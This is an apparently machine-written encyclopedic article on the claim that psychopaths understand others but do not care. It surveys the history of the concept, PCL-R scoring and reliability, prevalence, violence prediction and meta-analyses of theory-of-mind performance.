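# Psychopathy as intact social understanding without moral motivation

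## The claim that psychopaths understand others without caring

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation of other people, impulsivity and antisocial conduct. People have these traits to different degrees, and researchers usually use "psychopath" to mean someone with a high score on a rating scale such as the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). The DSM, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, lists antisocial personality disorder instead of psychopathy. This is a broader category based mostly on persistent rule-breaking. Heilskov (2026) notes in *The Great American Disorder* that psychopathy has been absent from the official manuals for almost half a century, but that the concept is still used in forensic research and the wider culture.

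Psychopaths are often described as understanding what other people think and feel but not being moved by it. This description covers several different abilities, and researchers dispute some parts of it.

Jack Henry Abbott, an American convict, left what looks like a first-hand report of psychopathy. In *State-Raised Convict*, an essay from his book of prison letters, Abbott (1981) wrote that he knew a whole spectrum of emotions “only through words”. He could imagine feeling them, and so could “know, therefore, what they are”, but he did not feel them. *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?* (Nerantzi, 2025) introduces him as a diagnosed psychopath and compares him to a machine that recognises emotions but has none. His life seems to fit that description. According to *The Murderer, the Writer, the Reckoning* in The New York Review of Books, he killed a fellow prisoner in 1966, got parole in June 1981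 with the novelist Norman Mailer among his supporters, and six weeks later stabbed to death Richard Adan, the 22-year-old night manager of a diner.

Still, Abbott's account is weak evidence for the description. He attributed the gap in his feelings to growing up in institutions (he was in foster care by the age of four and in reform school at twelve) and thought it had left him, at thirty-seven, with the passions of a boy. He also felt fear. His book *In the Belly of the Beast* describes him waking in a sweat in a Montreal hotel room after an escape in 1971, as the “stark terror” he had suppressed in prison came up in his dreams. The lines about words concern his own emotions, so they leave open whether he could tell that another man was frightened, whether the man's fright affected him, and whether either had any bearing on his use of a knife.

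### From moral insanity to Blair

The idea that a person's feelings can be disordered while their reason stays sound goes back at least to 1801, when the French physician Philippe Pinel described *manie sans délire*, or mania without delusion. His patients, in the translation quoted in *Moral insanity and psychological disorder*, might show no "change in the functions of the understanding" and still fall into bloody violence. In 1835 the English physician James Cowles Prichard widened the idea into "moral insanity", a derangement of the feelings, temper and habits without any remarkable defect of intellect. This diagnosis did not require violence. *J. C. Prichard's Concept of Moral Insanity* describes a man who had spent himself deep into debt. His examining doctor, Symonds, could find no intellectual error but still certified him as morally insane.

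In *A Note on Moral Insanity and Psychopathic Disorders*, Whitlock re-examined the original cases and disputed the claim, often made in textbooks, that Prichard's patients were the first psychopaths on record. Prichard mostly used “moral” to mean emotional. His patients had mania, epilepsy or obsessional neurosis, one was probably in the early stages of dementia, and nearly all had led blameless lives until they fell ill. Whitlock thought that only one of Pinel's three examples resembled a modern psychopath. He found a closer precursor in “moral imbecility”, a nineteenth-century label for people who had behaved viciously since childhood, which British law adopted in 1913. Prichard did pass on a division of the mind into intellect and feeling, and the suggestion that illness could affect one without the other.

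By the early twentieth century, psychiatrists were using "psychopathic" for almost any odd or troublesome condition. Hervey Cleckley, an American psychiatrist, tried to narrow the word in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). About an eighth of the patients at the Georgia hospital where he worked fitted no existing diagnosis, according to The New Republic's *The Man Who Invented the "Psychopath"*. They talked pleasantly and passed every mental examination, but could not lead normal lives. Cleckley gave sixteen criteria for recognising them, including charm, good intelligence, absence of delusions, insincerity, lack of remorse, general poverty of emotion, and antisocial acts with no adequate motive.

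One of these patients, Max, a veteran and boxer, declared himself an artist and sculpted religious figures out of chewed bread, which he gave to the hospital staff. In return he asked for permission to go out and buy paints, then for a private room as a studio, then for parole. The staff agreed each time. Soon after his release, he got into a bar fight and beat his wife. Max could evidently read the staff well enough to get what he wanted from them, but he could not keep what he had gained. Cleckley's patients were typically like this. They stole for little gain and ruined their own prospects along with other people's. The image of the psychopath as a cool schemer who understands everybody and profits by it comes more from later books and films than from Cleckley.

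Cleckley's own explanation also differs from the description now common under his influence. Larsen (2020), in *Psychopathy as moral blindness*, quotes Cleckley comparing the psychopath to a colour-blind man. Cleckley says that goodness, evil, love and horror have no real meaning for the psychopath, who is “lacking in the ability to see that others are moved”. This is a failure of understanding, hidden by fluent speech. Robert Hare, the Canadian psychologist who developed the PCL-R, reused the comparison in 1993, describing a colour-blind driver who stops at a red light because he has learned that red is the one at the top. However, Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, credit Cleckley with the view that psychopaths understand emotional information but fail to use it to guide their behaviour. His book supports both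 readings, since he also insisted that his patients' reasoning and spoken value judgements were sound.

Maaike Cima and colleagues stated the indifference view most plainly in 2010, concluding, in words quoted by Larsen, that psychopaths “know what is right or wrong, but simply don't care”. A psychopath who had only memorised a substitute for understanding would behave like an indifferent one in familiar situations. The two should behave differently in unfamiliar situations, where memorisation doesn't help. Similarly, Hare's colour-blind driver, who relies on the position of traffic lights, would not know when to stop if the lights were mounted sideways.

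James Blair, a British psychologist and neuroscientist, made the contrast testable by experiment. From the 1990s he argued that psychopathic people can work out what others think but lack much of the normal emotional response to others' fear and sadness. As Larsen summarises his theory, this weak response then impairs moral learning, because people learn which acts are unacceptable chiefly through negative emotions.

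### Three things called empathy

Suppose Ana is opening an envelope that she believes holds a new contract, but her colleague Tom knows it holds a dismissal letter. If Tom understands that Ana expects a contract, he is using theory of mind, the ability to work out other people's beliefs, intentions and feelings, which many researchers call cognitive empathy. If he also works out that she is hopeful now and will be crushed when she reads the letter, he is using affective theory of mind, the part of that ability that deals with feelings. He can do this without feeling anything himself. If his stomach lurches as her face falls, he is experiencing affective empathy, an emotional response to another person's emotion.

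Tom could have any of these without the next. He might know what Ana believes but misjudge how much the job means to her, or he might judge that accurately and feel nothing, which would be useful to a swindler. Even if he feels the lurch, he may comfort her or leave the room because the sight is unpleasant. Nerantzi follows writers who count the motivation to help as a third component of empathy, beside the cognitive and the affective. Treating it separately makes it easier to see which component has failed.

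### Six links from cue to action

Responding decently to another person's distress involves at least six steps. A person has to notice a distress cue (a sign of fear, pain or sadness, such as a frightened face or crying), infer the state behind it, respond emotionally, learn from that response, judge the act that caused the distress, and be motivated by that judgement. The claim that psychopaths have intact understanding without moral motivation is a set of predictions about these steps, and each prediction could be false even if the others are true.

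| Link | If the description is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the cue | Psychopathic people detect a frightened face or a sob as readily as others do | They miss plain cues even when they are paying attention |
| Infer the state | They judge accurately what the other person believes, wants and feels | They make errors about feelings on a scale comparable to their loss of emotional response |
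| Respond emotionally | Their bodily and felt response is weak | Their response is of ordinary strength |
| Learn from the response | A victim's distress does little to put them off repeating the act | They learn normally from distress, or learn equally badly from every kind of consequence |
| Judge the act | They tell harmful acts from harmless ones and call the harmful ones wrong | They cannot draw the distinction, or can draw it only in familiar cases |
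| Be moved to act | The judgement carries little weight against what they want | They show ordinary restraint and helpfulness, or poor self-control fully accounts for the harm they do |

A failure early in the chain can look like a failure later in it. Someone who never looks at a frightened face will show no emotional response to it, and an observer may mistake that inattention for coldness. The last row can mislead in a similar way, because impulsive people often do things they care about avoiding.

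The rows for learning and judging are also hard to reconcile. If children learn that hurting people is wrong by responding to distress, as Blair proposed, then a child who barely responds to it should grow into an adult with damaged moral judgement. But on the indifference view, the adult's judgement is fine. Both can be true only if the child can learn the same thing another way, for instance by being told the rules. That leaves the question of whether being told the rules gives the child the same knowledge as responding to distress would.

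Theories about the later links focus mainly on two parts of the brain. The amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe, behind the temple, is involved in learning about threats and responding to emotional signals such as a fearful expression. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets, helps a person weigh options by how good or bad their outcomes would be. Theorists who think psychopathic people lack the emotional response look for a fault in the amygdala, while those who think the response never affects their choices look for one in the vmPFC. Both regions have many other functions, so unusual activity in either cannot by itself show which link is broken.

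### Effect sizes, null results and dissociations

Psychologists often express the strength of a relation as a correlation, *r*, which runs from -1 to 1. A correlation of around 0.1 is small, and one of around 0.3 is moderate. Squaring it gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so a correlation of 0.3 between psychopathy and poor recognition of fear would leave 91 per cent of the variation in recognition unrelated to psychopathy, and a correlation of 0.1 would leave 99 per cent. A correlation of either size might be real and worth explaining, but it would not justify the claim that psychopaths cannot recognise fear.

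The claim that psychopaths' social understanding is intact depends on evidence that they have no deficit, which is hard to show. A null result is a test that finds no statistically significant relation. By convention, a relation is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 5 per cent of the time. Small studies often miss real relations. A study with 40 participants has slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting one of 0.1 requires nearly 800. So when a team tests a few dozen prisoners and finds no significant deficit in theory of mind, the prisoners may still have a moderate one. A null result becomes informative when the sample is large enough to rule out any deficit big enough to matter.

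The whole description needs more than this, because it is about a difference between two abilities. Imagine that 60 people take a test of affective empathy and a test of theory of mind. Psychopathy correlates at -0.30 with the affective test, which is significant (*p* = 0.02), and at -0.20 with theory of mind, which is not (*p* = 0.13). The two correlations differ by only 0.10, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size in a sample of 60. To conclude that psychopathy impairs feeling and spares understanding, the researchers would have to test the gap itself, which would not be significant here.

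Even a significant gap between scores on two tests can mislead if one test is harder or more precise, since a general weakness shows up first on the more sensitive test. Researchers therefore look for a double dissociation, in which a second group shows the opposite pattern. Blair proposed autism as that second group, with impaired inference about other minds but a comparatively intact emotional response to distress. If each group does worse than the other on a different test, test difficulty cannot explain both results.

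In an online survey of 515 adults from the general population, Campos and colleagues found that boldness, a cluster of traits that includes social dominance and low reactivity to stress, was associated with higher cognitive empathy but lower affective empathy. A single overall deficit in empathy could not produce these opposite effects. Meanness, which covers callousness and exploiting others, was associated with less of both kinds of empathy. In this sample, the common description of psychopaths as people who read others well but feel little therefore fitted boldness better than meanness. However, the participants were describing themselves, and socially confident people may overrate how well they read others.

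## How psychopathy is defined, measured and divided into types

Campos and colleagues asked members of the public to describe themselves. In most research on psychopathic offenders, a trained examiner instead rates prisoners on the PCL-R. The two methods often pick out different people, so a finding about "psychopaths" depends partly on how the researchers identified them.

### How an examiner scores the PCL-R

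The examiner reads records such as court papers and prison files, and interviews the person about their schooling, work, relationships and offences. The interview usually lasts 90 minutes, according to Ray, Hall and colleagues in *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles*. The records matter because the person may lie. If the person claims ten years of steady work, for example, the examiner can look for the employer in the file.

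The examiner then scores 20 items, giving each a 0 if it does not apply, 1 if it applies in part and 2 if it clearly applies. On "lack of remorse or guilt", a man who says he is sorry for a robbery but spends the interview complaining about his sentence might get a 1. Totals range from 0 to 40. Ismail and Looman (2018), in *Field Inter-Rater Reliability of the Psychopathy Checklist–Revised*, give 30 as the cut-off for psychopathy, the usual figure in North America. Clinicians and researchers in Europe often use 25.

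Some items tend to occur together. Hare places 18 of the 20 items in four groups, called facets (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022, *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults*). Two facets make up each factor.

| Factor | Facet | Items | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor 1 | Interpersonal | Superficial charm, grandiose self-worth, pathological lying, manipulation | 8 |
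| Factor 1 | Affective | Lack of remorse, shallow emotion, callousness, failure to accept responsibility | 8 |
| Factor 2 | Lifestyle | Need for stimulation, living off others, lack of realistic goals, impulsivity, irresponsibility | 10 |
| Factor 2 | Antisocial | Poor behavioural control, early behaviour problems, juvenile delinquency, breach of conditional release, many types of crime | 10 |
| Neither | None | Promiscuous sexual behaviour, many short marital relationships | 4 |

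The two factors correlate at about 0.5, which means they share about a quarter of their variation. Someone can therefore score high on one and low on the other.

### Two prisoners with the same total

Consider two imaginary prisoners, Martin and Dean, who both score 26.

| | Martin | Dean |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal (of 8) | 8 | 2 |
| Affective (of 8) | 8 | 2 |
| Lifestyle (of 10) | 5 | 10 |
| Antisocial (of 10) | 3 | 10 |
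| Remaining two items (of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Total (of 40) | 26 | 26 |

Martin charms people, lies to them and feels no remorse, but has a short criminal record. Dean has been in trouble since childhood and acts on impulse, but he is attached to his family and feels bad about the people he has hurt. A clinician would call both men psychopaths using a cut-off score of 25, but neither using a cut-off of 30. Only Martin fits the description of someone who understands others without caring about them. If a researcher put both men in a "psychopathic" group and measured their response to a crying child, the group's average response might not match either man's.

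Even a total of 30 does not guarantee a lack of remorse. The items outside the affective facet are worth up to 32 points, so a person could in principle pass the North American cut-off with a zero on all four affective items. This would be very unusual, because the facets correlate, but profiles somewhat like Dean's are common. Olver, Stockdale and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability and Validity of the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised in the Assessment of Risk*, grouped 385 men in a maximum-security prison by their facet scores and found that 47 per cent were high on all four facets, 39 per cent were high mainly on Factor 2, and 14 per cent were low on all four. No group resembled Martin, perhaps because people like him are less likely to end up in a maximum-security prison.

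### Whether crime and boldness belong to psychopathy

In 2001 David Cooke and Christine Michie, researchers at Glasgow Caledonian University, proposed dropping the five items in the antisocial facet and the two that belong to neither factor. They sorted the remaining 13 into three factors: an arrogant and deceitful manner, deficient emotional experience, and impulsive, irresponsible behaviour. In their view, crime is a possible consequence of psychopathy and should not count as a symptom.

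One reason for leaving crime out of the definition of psychopathy is to avoid circularity. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, pointed out that if the definition includes rape and murder, it makes little sense to assess a psychopath's risk of committing them. This was a practical problem in Britain, which had a programme that detained people on the assumption that their personality disorders made them dangerous.

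Hare and his colleagues objected that the three-factor model had statistical faults, including negative estimates of variance, a quantity that cannot be negative. They kept antisocial behaviour as a fourth facet and regard it as integral to psychopathy. Hecht, Latzman and Lilienfeld, in *The Psychological Treatment of Psychopathy*, describe whether it is integral as an unresolved question. They note that Cleckley did not consider crime a necessary feature, and that Hare added criminal behaviour and removed most of Cleckley's signs of good adjustment as he developed the checklist.

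The narrower definition is safer for testing claims about caring. PCL-R totals already count some harmful behaviour, so using them to test whether uncaring people do more harm is partly circular.

Researchers also disagree about whether psychopathy includes the signs of good adjustment that Hare removed. The psychologist Christopher Patrick and his colleagues proposed the triarchic model, which divides psychopathy into boldness (social confidence and calm under stress), meanness and disinhibition (poor control of impulses). It leaves crime out of the definition. Supporters of including boldness can point to Cleckley's charming, untroubled patients. Critics reply that boldness is healthy and largely unrelated to PCL-R scores. Supporters answer that Hare developed the PCL-R among prisoners, so it may give too little weight to traits that help people do well.

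In the survey by Campos and colleagues, the popular image of the psychopath fitted boldness better than meanness. If boldness is not part of psychopathy, that result is not evidence about psychopaths.

In *Psychopathy Deconstructed and Reconstructed* (2014), Lilienfeld, Watts and colleagues blame much of this disagreement on the long separation between research on psychopathy and research on normal personality. They propose breaking psychopathy down into normal personality traits and rebuilding it from them.

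### Questionnaires and measures for children

Most people have no prison file, so researchers who study the general population usually rely on questionnaires. The Psychopathic Personality Inventory (PPI) has 187 items, and its revised version (PPI-R) has 154. Both have one factor for fearless dominance, which is close to boldness, and one for self-centred impulsivity. The coldheartedness scale belongs to neither factor, so researchers who analyse only the two factors leave out the PPI trait closest to not caring. The Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (LSRP) has 26 items. The Self-Report Psychopathy Scale (SRP) follows Hare's four facets.

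In children and adolescents, researchers measure callous-unemotional traits, meaning low guilt, low empathy and shallow emotion, which they treat as a forerunner of Factor 1. *Psychopathy and dangerousness* (Gillespie, Jones and Garofalo) cites evidence that researchers can assess these traits reliably in children as young as two. Clinicians using the DSM can record them as "limited prosocial emotions" when they diagnose conduct disorder, a pattern of serious rule-breaking and aggression.

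### Primary, secondary and "successful" psychopaths

Researchers often distinguish two types of psychopathic people. Primary psychopaths are callous and have little anxiety. Secondary psychopaths may behave just as badly, but they are anxious and emotionally volatile, and some theorists trace their condition to early adversity. These types are easy to confuse with Factor 1 and Factor 2, especially because the LSRP has scores called "primary" and "secondary", but offenders of both types usually score high on both factors. Because the PCL-R has no item for anxiety, two people with identical scores on every item could still belong to different types. If only primary psychopaths have a weak emotional response, mixing the types in a study could hide it.

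"Successful" psychopaths have strong psychopathic traits but do well in life. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) describes an online survey in which the psychologist Kevin Dutton gave the LSRP to 5,400 people. Among British occupations, chief executives and lawyers scored highest, and care assistants and nurses scored lowest. Priests and civil servants were also in the top ten. These results suggest that people in some jobs describe themselves as more psychopathic than people in other jobs do, but they do not show that the traits helped them succeed.

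### Antisocial personality disorder and prevalence

Antisocial personality disorder took its present form because psychiatrists wanted a diagnosis they could agree on. In the 1960s the American sociologist Lee Robins traced more than 500 people who had attended a child guidance clinic as delinquents 30 years earlier. According to Hecht and colleagues, her criteria relied heavily on behaviour because researchers thought they could assess it more reliably than remorse. The DSM took a similar approach in 1980.

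As a result, most people with psychopathy also qualify for antisocial personality disorder, but, as *Executive functions in psychopathy* notes, the reverse is not true. Hecht and colleagues report that 50 to 80 per cent of prisoners have antisocial personality disorder, and that about a fifth of those with the disorder meet the PCL-R criteria for psychopathy. Most people in a study of prisoners with the disorder are therefore not psychopaths. The current DSM does mention "psychopathic features" in a section on emerging models, as a variant of antisocial personality disorder marked by low anxiety, low social withdrawal and attention seeking.

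Estimates of how many people are psychopaths vary widely. In 2021, Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 15 studies of 11,497 adults and estimated the rate in the general population at 4.5 per cent, but rates in individual samples ran from 0 to 21 per cent. The rate was 1.2 per cent in studies using the PCL-R or its short version and 5.4 per cent in studies using other instruments. It was 1.9 per cent in community samples, 8.1 per cent among university students and 12.9 per cent among employees of certain organisations, although the last figure comes from only three studies with 668 people. Among men it was 7.9 per cent, and among women 2.9 per cent. In the North American prison samples used for the PCL-R's norms, the rate was 15.7 per cent for men and 10.3 per cent for women.

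Part of this variation comes from researchers using different cut-offs. Psychopathic traits differ by degree, so any cut-off is a convention. Two teams counted students as psychopathic if they agreed with at least half of the LSRP's 16 "primary" statements, a much looser standard than a score of 30 on the PCL-R.

In their later Spanish study, Sanz-García and colleagues translated six definitions of psychopathy into scores on a general personality questionnaire and applied them all to the same 682 adults. They estimated the prevalence at about 0.55 per cent and found no significant difference between men and women. However, 0.55 per cent of this sample is only about four people, too few for a useful comparison of the sexes.

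### How far raters agree

Researchers measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the raters give each person identical scores and close to 0 when the differences in scores come almost entirely from the raters and from chance. Ismail and Looman compared two routine assessments of each of 178 Canadian sex offenders, done by different clinicians and typically about two years apart. Agreement was 0.90 for the total score, 0.90 for Factor 2 and 0.78 for Factor 1. Most pairs of total scores were within three points of each other, but the largest gap was 15.

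Among men who scored 25 or more at the first assessment, agreement on the total score fell to 0.63. Some of this fall is expected, because people within a narrow range of scores differ less from one another. But the usual cut-offs lie in this range, so a difference of a few points can change whether a man is classified as psychopathic.

Agreement is often worse in court. Ismail and Looman cite a Texas sample of 23 sex offenders in which agreement between prosecution and defence experts was only 0.39. In *Reliability of Risk Assessment Measures Used in Sexually Violent Predator Proceedings*, Miller, Otto and colleagues found agreement of 0.60 for the PCL-R and 0.78 for the Static-99, another tool for assessing sex offenders' risk.

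In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files, and misled them into believing they worked for either the prosecution or the defence. Those who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores, by up to 0.85 of a standard deviation. Differences between the offenders cannot explain this, because everyone had the same files.

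PCL-R scores also depend partly on who does the scoring. Palo Alto University's *Evaluator Differences in PCL-R Scores Suggest Need for Training* summarises a study of 14 evaluators who had assessed 558 Texas offenders. The evaluators differed widely in how they scored every factor and facet, though the differences were smaller among the 11 who had attended a training workshop.

Raters generally agree least about Factor 1, which includes remorse and callousness. Low agreement makes any real correlation with those traits look weaker than it is. In a Swedish sample of prisoners serving life sentences, agreement on Factor 1 was 0.62. At that level of agreement, a true correlation of 0.30 between Factor 1 and another measure would appear as about 0.24 (0.30 multiplied by the square root of 0.62), even if the other measure had no measurement error.

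### Whether questionnaires can replace clinicians

Self-report totals correlate with PCL-R totals at about 0.29 to 0.44. The correlations are higher for Factor 2, at 0.38 to 0.68, but some researchers have found that the two methods share less than 3 per cent of their variation on Factor 1, equivalent to a correlation below about 0.17. A student who scores high on a callousness questionnaire may therefore have little in common with a prisoner whom a clinician rates as callous.

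To check whether psychopaths lie on questionnaires, Ray and colleagues combined 45 studies that had also measured whether people were trying to look good or exaggerating their problems. People with higher psychopathy scores were slightly less likely to present themselves favourably (*r* = -0.11) and more likely to exaggerate problems (*r* = 0.27). Factor 1 scores had no significant overall relation to either tendency. Participants in this research usually had little to gain by lying, but a prisoner seeking parole has a reason to look good. There is some evidence that people with psychopathic traits are better than others at lowering their scores when they try.

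### How strongly scores predict violence

In an umbrella review (a review of existing reviews), Gillespie and colleagues combined 17 results from 10 meta-analyses, covering about 77,000 participants, and found a correlation of 0.284 between psychopathy and dangerousness. They defined dangerousness broadly, to include reoffending, misconduct in prison and self-reported aggression. The correlation is moderate and leaves about 92 per cent of the variation in dangerousness unexplained.

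The correlation was 0.335 for questionnaires and 0.210 for clinicians' ratings. The questionnaire figure may be too high, because some participants reported on both their own personality and aggression. Gillespie and colleagues rated 21 of the 33 reviews they examined as low quality and only three as high quality, but removing the low-quality results barely changed the pooled estimate.

They did not have enough data to compare the two factors. Olver and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which violence in institutions correlated at 0.12 with Factor 1 and 0.22 with Factor 2. In their own sample of 385 prisoners, Factor 1 predicted disciplinary offences and Factor 2 did not. But their analysis controlled for previous violence and childhood conduct problems, which overlap heavily with Factor 2. Overall, a history of impulsive and antisocial behaviour seems to predict violence better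 than callousness does. The link between psychopathy and violence is therefore weak evidence that psychopathic people are violent because they do not care.

Researchers disagree about whether courts should use these scores. In 2020 a group led by the psychologist David DeMatteo argued against using the PCL-R to predict serious prison violence in death-penalty cases, in a statement that Palo Alto University's *What not to use in assessing risk for institutional violence* summarises. Olver and colleagues, including Hare, who receives royalties from PCL-R sales, replied that the test predicts such violence about as well as tools designed for the purpose. They still opposed basing life-or-death decisions on any single test.

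### Who takes part in the research

Most studies using the PCL-R compare high-scoring prisoners with low-scoring ones. This helps to separate the effects of psychopathy from those of imprisonment, but it leaves out people like Martin who have never been convicted. The low scorers may also have problems with empathy or self-control, so a study can find no difference between the groups even if both differ from the general public.

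Drug and alcohol problems are common in prisons and are associated mainly with Factor 2. Heavy use can impair self-control and alter the brain. Researchers who do not account for it may mistake the effects of years of drinking or cocaine use for those of psychopathy.

Hare developed the checklist largely through work with male offenders, and most people in offender samples are still men. Some researchers have failed to find the same two factors in women or in African-American offenders, so the same score may not mean the same thing in every group. By contrast, men made up only 22 to 44 per cent of participants in the university samples that Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed in 2021. If a student survey and a prison study produce different results on how well psychopathic people read faces, the cause could be the setting, the way of measuring psychopathy or the proportion of men.

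## How well psychopathic people work out what others think and feel

If psychopathic people understand others without caring about them, they should do well on tests of theory of mind. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, usually by giving people stories, photographs or film clips and comparing each person's number of correct answers with their psychopathy score.

### What the tests ask people to do

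In a false-belief story, a character lacks information that the reader has. If Maria leaves her phone in a drawer and her brother moves it to a shelf while she is out, she will look for it in the drawer. Harder questions concern beliefs about beliefs, such as where the brother expects Maria to look if he doesn't know that she watched him through the window. Most adults find the simple version trivial, so researchers who test adults often use longer stories about lies, jokes and bluffs.

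Faux pas stories describe someone who gives offence by accident. A guest might tell her host that his hallway is a hideous colour, not knowing that he had just painted it. The participant has to notice the blunder, explain that the guest didn't mean to offend, and say how the host felt.

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, usually called the Eyes test, has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes. For each photograph, the participant chooses which of four adjectives best describes what the person is thinking or feeling.

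The Movie for the Assessment of Social Cognition (MASC) is a 15-minute film about four friends who meet for dinner, flirt, tease and misunderstand one another. It stops for 45 scored questions about what the characters think, intend or feel. A wrong answer can come from reading too little into the scene, such as missing the point of a sarcastic remark, or too much, such as thinking a polite remark is part of a plot.

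In tests of empathic accuracy, participants watch recordings of real people talking about emotional events and judge what the speakers felt. Researchers compare these judgements with the speakers' own reports. Michelle Brook and David Kosson gave such a test to 103 American offenders in 2013 and found that those with higher psychopathy scores were less accurate.

François Quesque and Yves Rossetti argued in 2020 that many of these tests do not measure theory of mind. They proposed that passing a test should require a person to represent someone else's mental state and to keep it separate from their own. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) applied these two criteria to the tests used in research on psychopathy.

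| Test | Requires representing a mental state | Requires separating it from one's own |
|---|---|---|
| False-belief stories | Yes | Yes |
| Faux pas stories | Yes | Yes |
| MASC film | Yes | Yes |
| Cartoons about what a character intends | Yes | No |
| Eyes test | No | No |
| Brook and Kosson's test | No | No |

The Eyes test fails because a person could learn that narrowed eyes go with the word "suspicious" without thinking about anyone's mind. Some researchers think it tests emotion recognition, or partly vocabulary. It is still one of the most widely used tests in this field.

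### Early studies that found no deficit

In 1996 Blair and his colleagues used stories about mental states to test 25 psychopathic and 25 non-psychopathic men in British institutions. The two groups did about equally well. In 2003 Rebecca Richell, Blair and others got a similar result when they gave the Eyes test to 19 psychopathic men and 18 others. These results became the main experimental support for the claim that psychopaths have intact theory of mind.

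The samples were too small to support that claim. With 25 people in each group, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is large, about 0.8 of a standard deviation.

In 2004, Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam tested psychopathic offenders with stories about faux pas. According to *No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022), the offenders noticed and understood the blunders as well as a matched control group, but were worse at understanding how the offended person felt afterwards. This would fit a deficit limited to affective theory of mind.

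In a master's thesis at the University of Lausanne, *A Systematic Review of Theory of Mind Abilities in Psychopathy*, Ismaili (2021) reviewed 24 studies of adults and concluded that most supported intact theory of mind. People with mainly interpersonal and affective traits tended to do as well as others or better, and people with mainly antisocial traits tended to do worse. However, small studies often find no deficit even when there is one, so pooling their results statistically is a better way to detect a small deficit than reviewing them one at a time.

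### The pooled results

Song and colleagues combined 142 effects from 42 studies, with 7,463 participants in total. They included only tests with right and wrong answers, and left out tests of recognising basic facial expressions such as fear. People with higher psychopathy scores tended to perform worse (pooled correlation -0.126, 95 per cent confidence interval -0.168 to -0.083). Removing outliers made little difference to this result.

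The typical study in the analysis had only about a 22 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of this size. An 80 per cent chance would require about 388 participants. This explains how the early studies could find no deficit even though a small one exists.

Song and colleagues also checked whether the correlation depended on who took part and how researchers tested them.

| Studies or traits compared | Correlations | Significant difference? |
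|---|---|---|
| Adults / children and adolescents | -0.147 / -0.111 | No |
| Prison, forensic and psychiatric samples / community samples | -0.107 / -0.170 | No |
| Clinicians' ratings of psychopathy / questionnaires | -0.123 / -0.129 | No |
| Tests about thoughts and beliefs / tests about feelings | -0.146 / -0.118 | No |
| Tests that meet both criteria / tests that do not | -0.112 / -0.135 | No |
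| Interpersonal and affective traits / lifestyle and antisocial traits | -0.130 / -0.112 | Yes |

Song and colleagues found a deficit of about the same size for thoughts and for feelings, whereas the popular description would lead one to expect a deficit mainly for feelings, or none at all. They also found the deficit with the tests that meet both criteria, so it is not just a product of the Eyes test.

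Song and colleagues' finding about traits is in the opposite direction from Ismaili's. The interpersonal and affective traits, which are supposed to make someone a skilled manipulator, were associated with slightly worse performance than the lifestyle and antisocial traits were. But the two correlations differ by only 0.018. They made eight such comparisons, and even if no difference were real, the chance of at least one significant result would be about one in three. The result gives more reason to doubt that callous people are especially good at reading others than to think they are especially bad at it.

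The figure for prison, forensic and psychiatric samples was not significant on its own. Its confidence interval ran from -0.237 to 0.023, so the data are compatible with a modest deficit or none. The evidence is therefore least clear for the people clinicians are most likely to call psychopaths.

### How large the deficit is

With a correlation of -0.126, psychopathy accounts for about 1.6 per cent of the variation in test scores.

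For two groups of equal size, the same correlation means that the more psychopathic group would score about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person from the more psychopathic group would score better about 43 per cent of the time. On the MASC, where scores in one sample had a standard deviation of 4.4 errors, the more psychopathic group would make about one extra error in 45 questions.

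Other conditions are much more strongly linked to impaired theory of mind than psychopathy is. Song and colleagues cite correlations with impairment of about 0.5 for schizophrenia, 0.3 for bipolar disorder, 0.28 for major depression and 0.21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. Psychopathic people do slightly worse on average, but most of them are about as good as anyone else at following what other people think and feel.

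### Psychopathic groups and antisocial groups

*Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy* (Campos, Pasion and colleagues, 2022) is a larger meta-analysis that included questionnaires as well as performance tests. Two of its authors also worked on the online survey that linked boldness to higher cognitive empathy. The meta-analysis contains two separate group comparisons. The figures below are differences in standard deviations, and negative numbers mean less empathy in the first group.

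| Groups compared | Cognitive empathy | Affective empathy |
|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy / low psychopathy (43 samples) | -0.22 | -0.40 |
| Antisocial / not antisocial (127 samples) | -0.43 | -0.13 |

The antisocial groups included offenders and people with conduct disorder or antisocial personality disorder. Where they could, Campos and colleagues removed people with high psychopathy scores from these groups. The two rows look like the double dissociation researchers hope to find, in which psychopathy mainly affects feeling and antisocial behaviour mainly affects understanding.

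The pattern was weaker when Campos and colleagues used correlations instead of comparing groups. Psychopathy correlated at -0.19 with cognitive empathy and -0.29 with affective empathy, but antisocial behaviour had almost the same correlation with both (-0.11 and -0.12).

The high-psychopathy groups showed a significant cognitive deficit only on questionnaires, not on performance tests, but the antisocial groups showed a larger cognitive deficit on performance tests than on questionnaires. Campos and colleagues suggest that poor inhibitory control may explain this, since a person has to set aside their own point of view to take someone else's.

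This makes the early findings of intact performance harder to interpret, because Blair and others usually compared psychopathic prisoners with other prisoners, who may be worse than the general public at working out what others think and feel.

### What people say about their own perspective-taking

Burghart and Mier pooled studies that used the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a questionnaire with scales for perspective-taking and concern about others. Psychopathy correlated at -0.22 with perspective-taking scores and -0.29 with concern scores. The correlation with perspective-taking is nearly twice as strong as the one Song and colleagues found with performance tests.

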